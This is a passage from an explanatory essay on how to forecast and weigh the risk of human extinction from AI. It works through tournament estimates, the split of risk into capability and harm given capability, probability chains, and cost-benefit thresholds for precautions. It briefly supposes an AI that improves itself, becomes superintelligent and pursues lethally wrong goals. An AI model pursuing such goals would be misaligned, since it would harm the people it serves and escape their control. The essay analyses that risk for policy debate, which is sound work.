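| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions cannot show whose estimate to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

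A more direct test of whether someone exaggerates small risks would need far fewer events. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events that were really one in a million, their estimates would imply that about five should happen, with a chance under 1% of none happening. Probably none would happen, so the exaggeration would be obvious. But this would show only that the person overestimates rare events of those kinds, and extinction by AI might be different. Humanity's long survival does not settle the matter either, because it is compatible with a moderate risk from each new technology.

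The lack of a good reference class does not mean the risk is small. Englander, replying to the essay, pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about which policies raise it.

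Other serious risks have the same problem. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jhrosenberg and a colleague describe nuclear war as close to a textbook case of an event without "statistics of past experience", and propose breaking it into parts to make it easier to forecast. Some of those parts may have useful reference classes even if nuclear war as a whole has none.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the uniqueness of AI risk is a matter of degree, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones. Their strongest point, about legitimacy, is that a government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain why, and a forecaster's guess of 3% is a poor explanation. But a person deciding what to work on, or a company deciding how carefully to test a model, does not need to convince every reasonable citizen.

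### Separating capability from harm

For a harm that requires some capability, the most useful way to divide the problem is

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm given capability)

The record of capability forecasts is evidence about how likely a capability is to arrive, and the record of false alarms is evidence about how likely it is to cause harm once people have it. Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability for a capability and a 5% probability of disaster if it arrives, then learns that sceptics have been too pessimistic about AI and that many past warnings were false. The invented numbers below show how each lesson would change those estimates.

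| | P(capability) | P(harm given capability) | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| After learning about the sceptics only | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| After learning about the false alarms only | 30% | 2.5% | 0.75% |
| After learning both | 80% | 2.5% | 2% |

Sceptics' errors about capability do not make a warning correct. In the table, they raise the risk from 1.5% to 4%, but the chance of disaster given the capability stays at 5%. For someone who already considers the capability 80% likely, more failed sceptics can raise the risk by at most a quarter, because no probability can exceed 100%. Two people who both expect superintelligence soon can therefore still disagree completely about the danger, and counting failed sceptics won't resolve their disagreement.

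The errors weaken any reassurance that depends on AI never gaining the capability, but not the view that AI would gain it and people would control it.

Mazur judged 42% of a set of health warnings to be false. That is a reason not to dismiss warnings as a group, but little more. It doesn't mean that a warning about superintelligence has a 58% chance of being right, because the health warnings concerned products and practices that already existed, and most of the harms were far smaller than extinction.

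The two probabilities may also both depend on when a capability arrives. If it arrives sooner than people expected, they have had less time to prepare, and harm may be more likely. Evidence that forecasters predicted dates that were too late could then raise both probabilities. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating both separately for an early arrival and a late one. The formula also leaves out the risk from harms that do not need the new capability.

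*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes the argument for extinction as a longer chain of three links, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and then has lethally wrong goals. If each link has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole chain is 12.5%. Adding links makes almost any conclusion look improbable, so each extra one should be a real requirement. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses the limits of such linear models of AI risk.

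Multiplying average estimates can hide how widely the possible risks vary. Suppose the probability of disaster given the capability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The average is about 10%, even though there is a 50% chance that the true figure is only 0.1%. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead for this reason, and calculates that the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AGI is more likely than not to be below 3%. Someone who has to act before learning which figure is right should still use the average, because it includes the dangerous case. Bates's point matters more if research could reveal the answer first. Such research would be very valuable because it would show whether expensive precautions were unnecessary or urgent.

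### What the two errors cost

A precaution can make sense even if the harm is unlikely, as with the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. Suppose a harm would cause a loss of $1,000, and a $10 precaution prevents it half the time. The precaution saves more than it costs, on average, if the probability of the harm is above 2%.

| | The harm is coming | The harm is not coming |
|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 1,000 | 0 |
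| Precaution | 510 on average | 10 |

The precaution saves 490 units on average if the danger is real and wastes 10 if it is not. It is worth taking when

probability of harm × share prevented × cost of harm > cost of precaution

which in this case means a probability above 2%. At 5%, doing nothing costs 50 units on average and taking the precaution costs 35.

The same calculation shows when a disagreement about probability matters. The next table uses the tournament's median estimates to compare three precautions that each prevent half the harm but differ in cost.

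| Cost of the precaution | Worth taking above | At 0.38% (superforecasters) | At 3% (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 2% | No | Yes |
| 100 | 20% | No | No |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of eight, but the groups would decide differently only about the precaution that costs 10. The thresholds depend on the invented cost of the harm. If extinction is ten times as bad as the table assumes, every threshold is a tenth as high, and the AI experts would accept even the most expensive precaution.

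Narayanan and Kapoor worry about how this test treats extinction, which some people regard as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent the lives of everyone who might ever be born. If the cost is infinite, any precaution passes the test at any probability above zero. AI as Normal Technology compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. An infinite cost also makes the calculation useless as a guide, because it would support both halting AI in case AI kills everyone and hurrying AI in case only AI can prevent extinction from another cause.

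A low probability does not justify a precaution that does not work, and it may not justify one that creates new dangers. If the precaution that costs 10 units also has a 1% chance of causing a separate harm of 1,000, its expected cost doubles to 20 and its threshold rises from 2% to 4%. The AI experts' median of 3% would then no longer justify it. It therefore matters whether restricting AI would make people safer, as its supporters expect, or less safe, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander adds that governments should check whether those policies would also help if the risk were high.

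The probability in the formula has to be the chance of harm *without* the precaution. Another reader of the essay explained why this is hard to define for AI. For an asteroid, it is the chance of a collision if nobody tries to deflect it. But companies try to make AI controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no clear version of the future in which nobody takes precautions.

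Planning is usually much cheaper than restriction, so a low probability of danger can justify it more easily. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend that governments prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way and decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider. Their examples include AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research. Waiting for such a sign saves money if the danger never comes, but it works only if the sign appears early enough for people to act.
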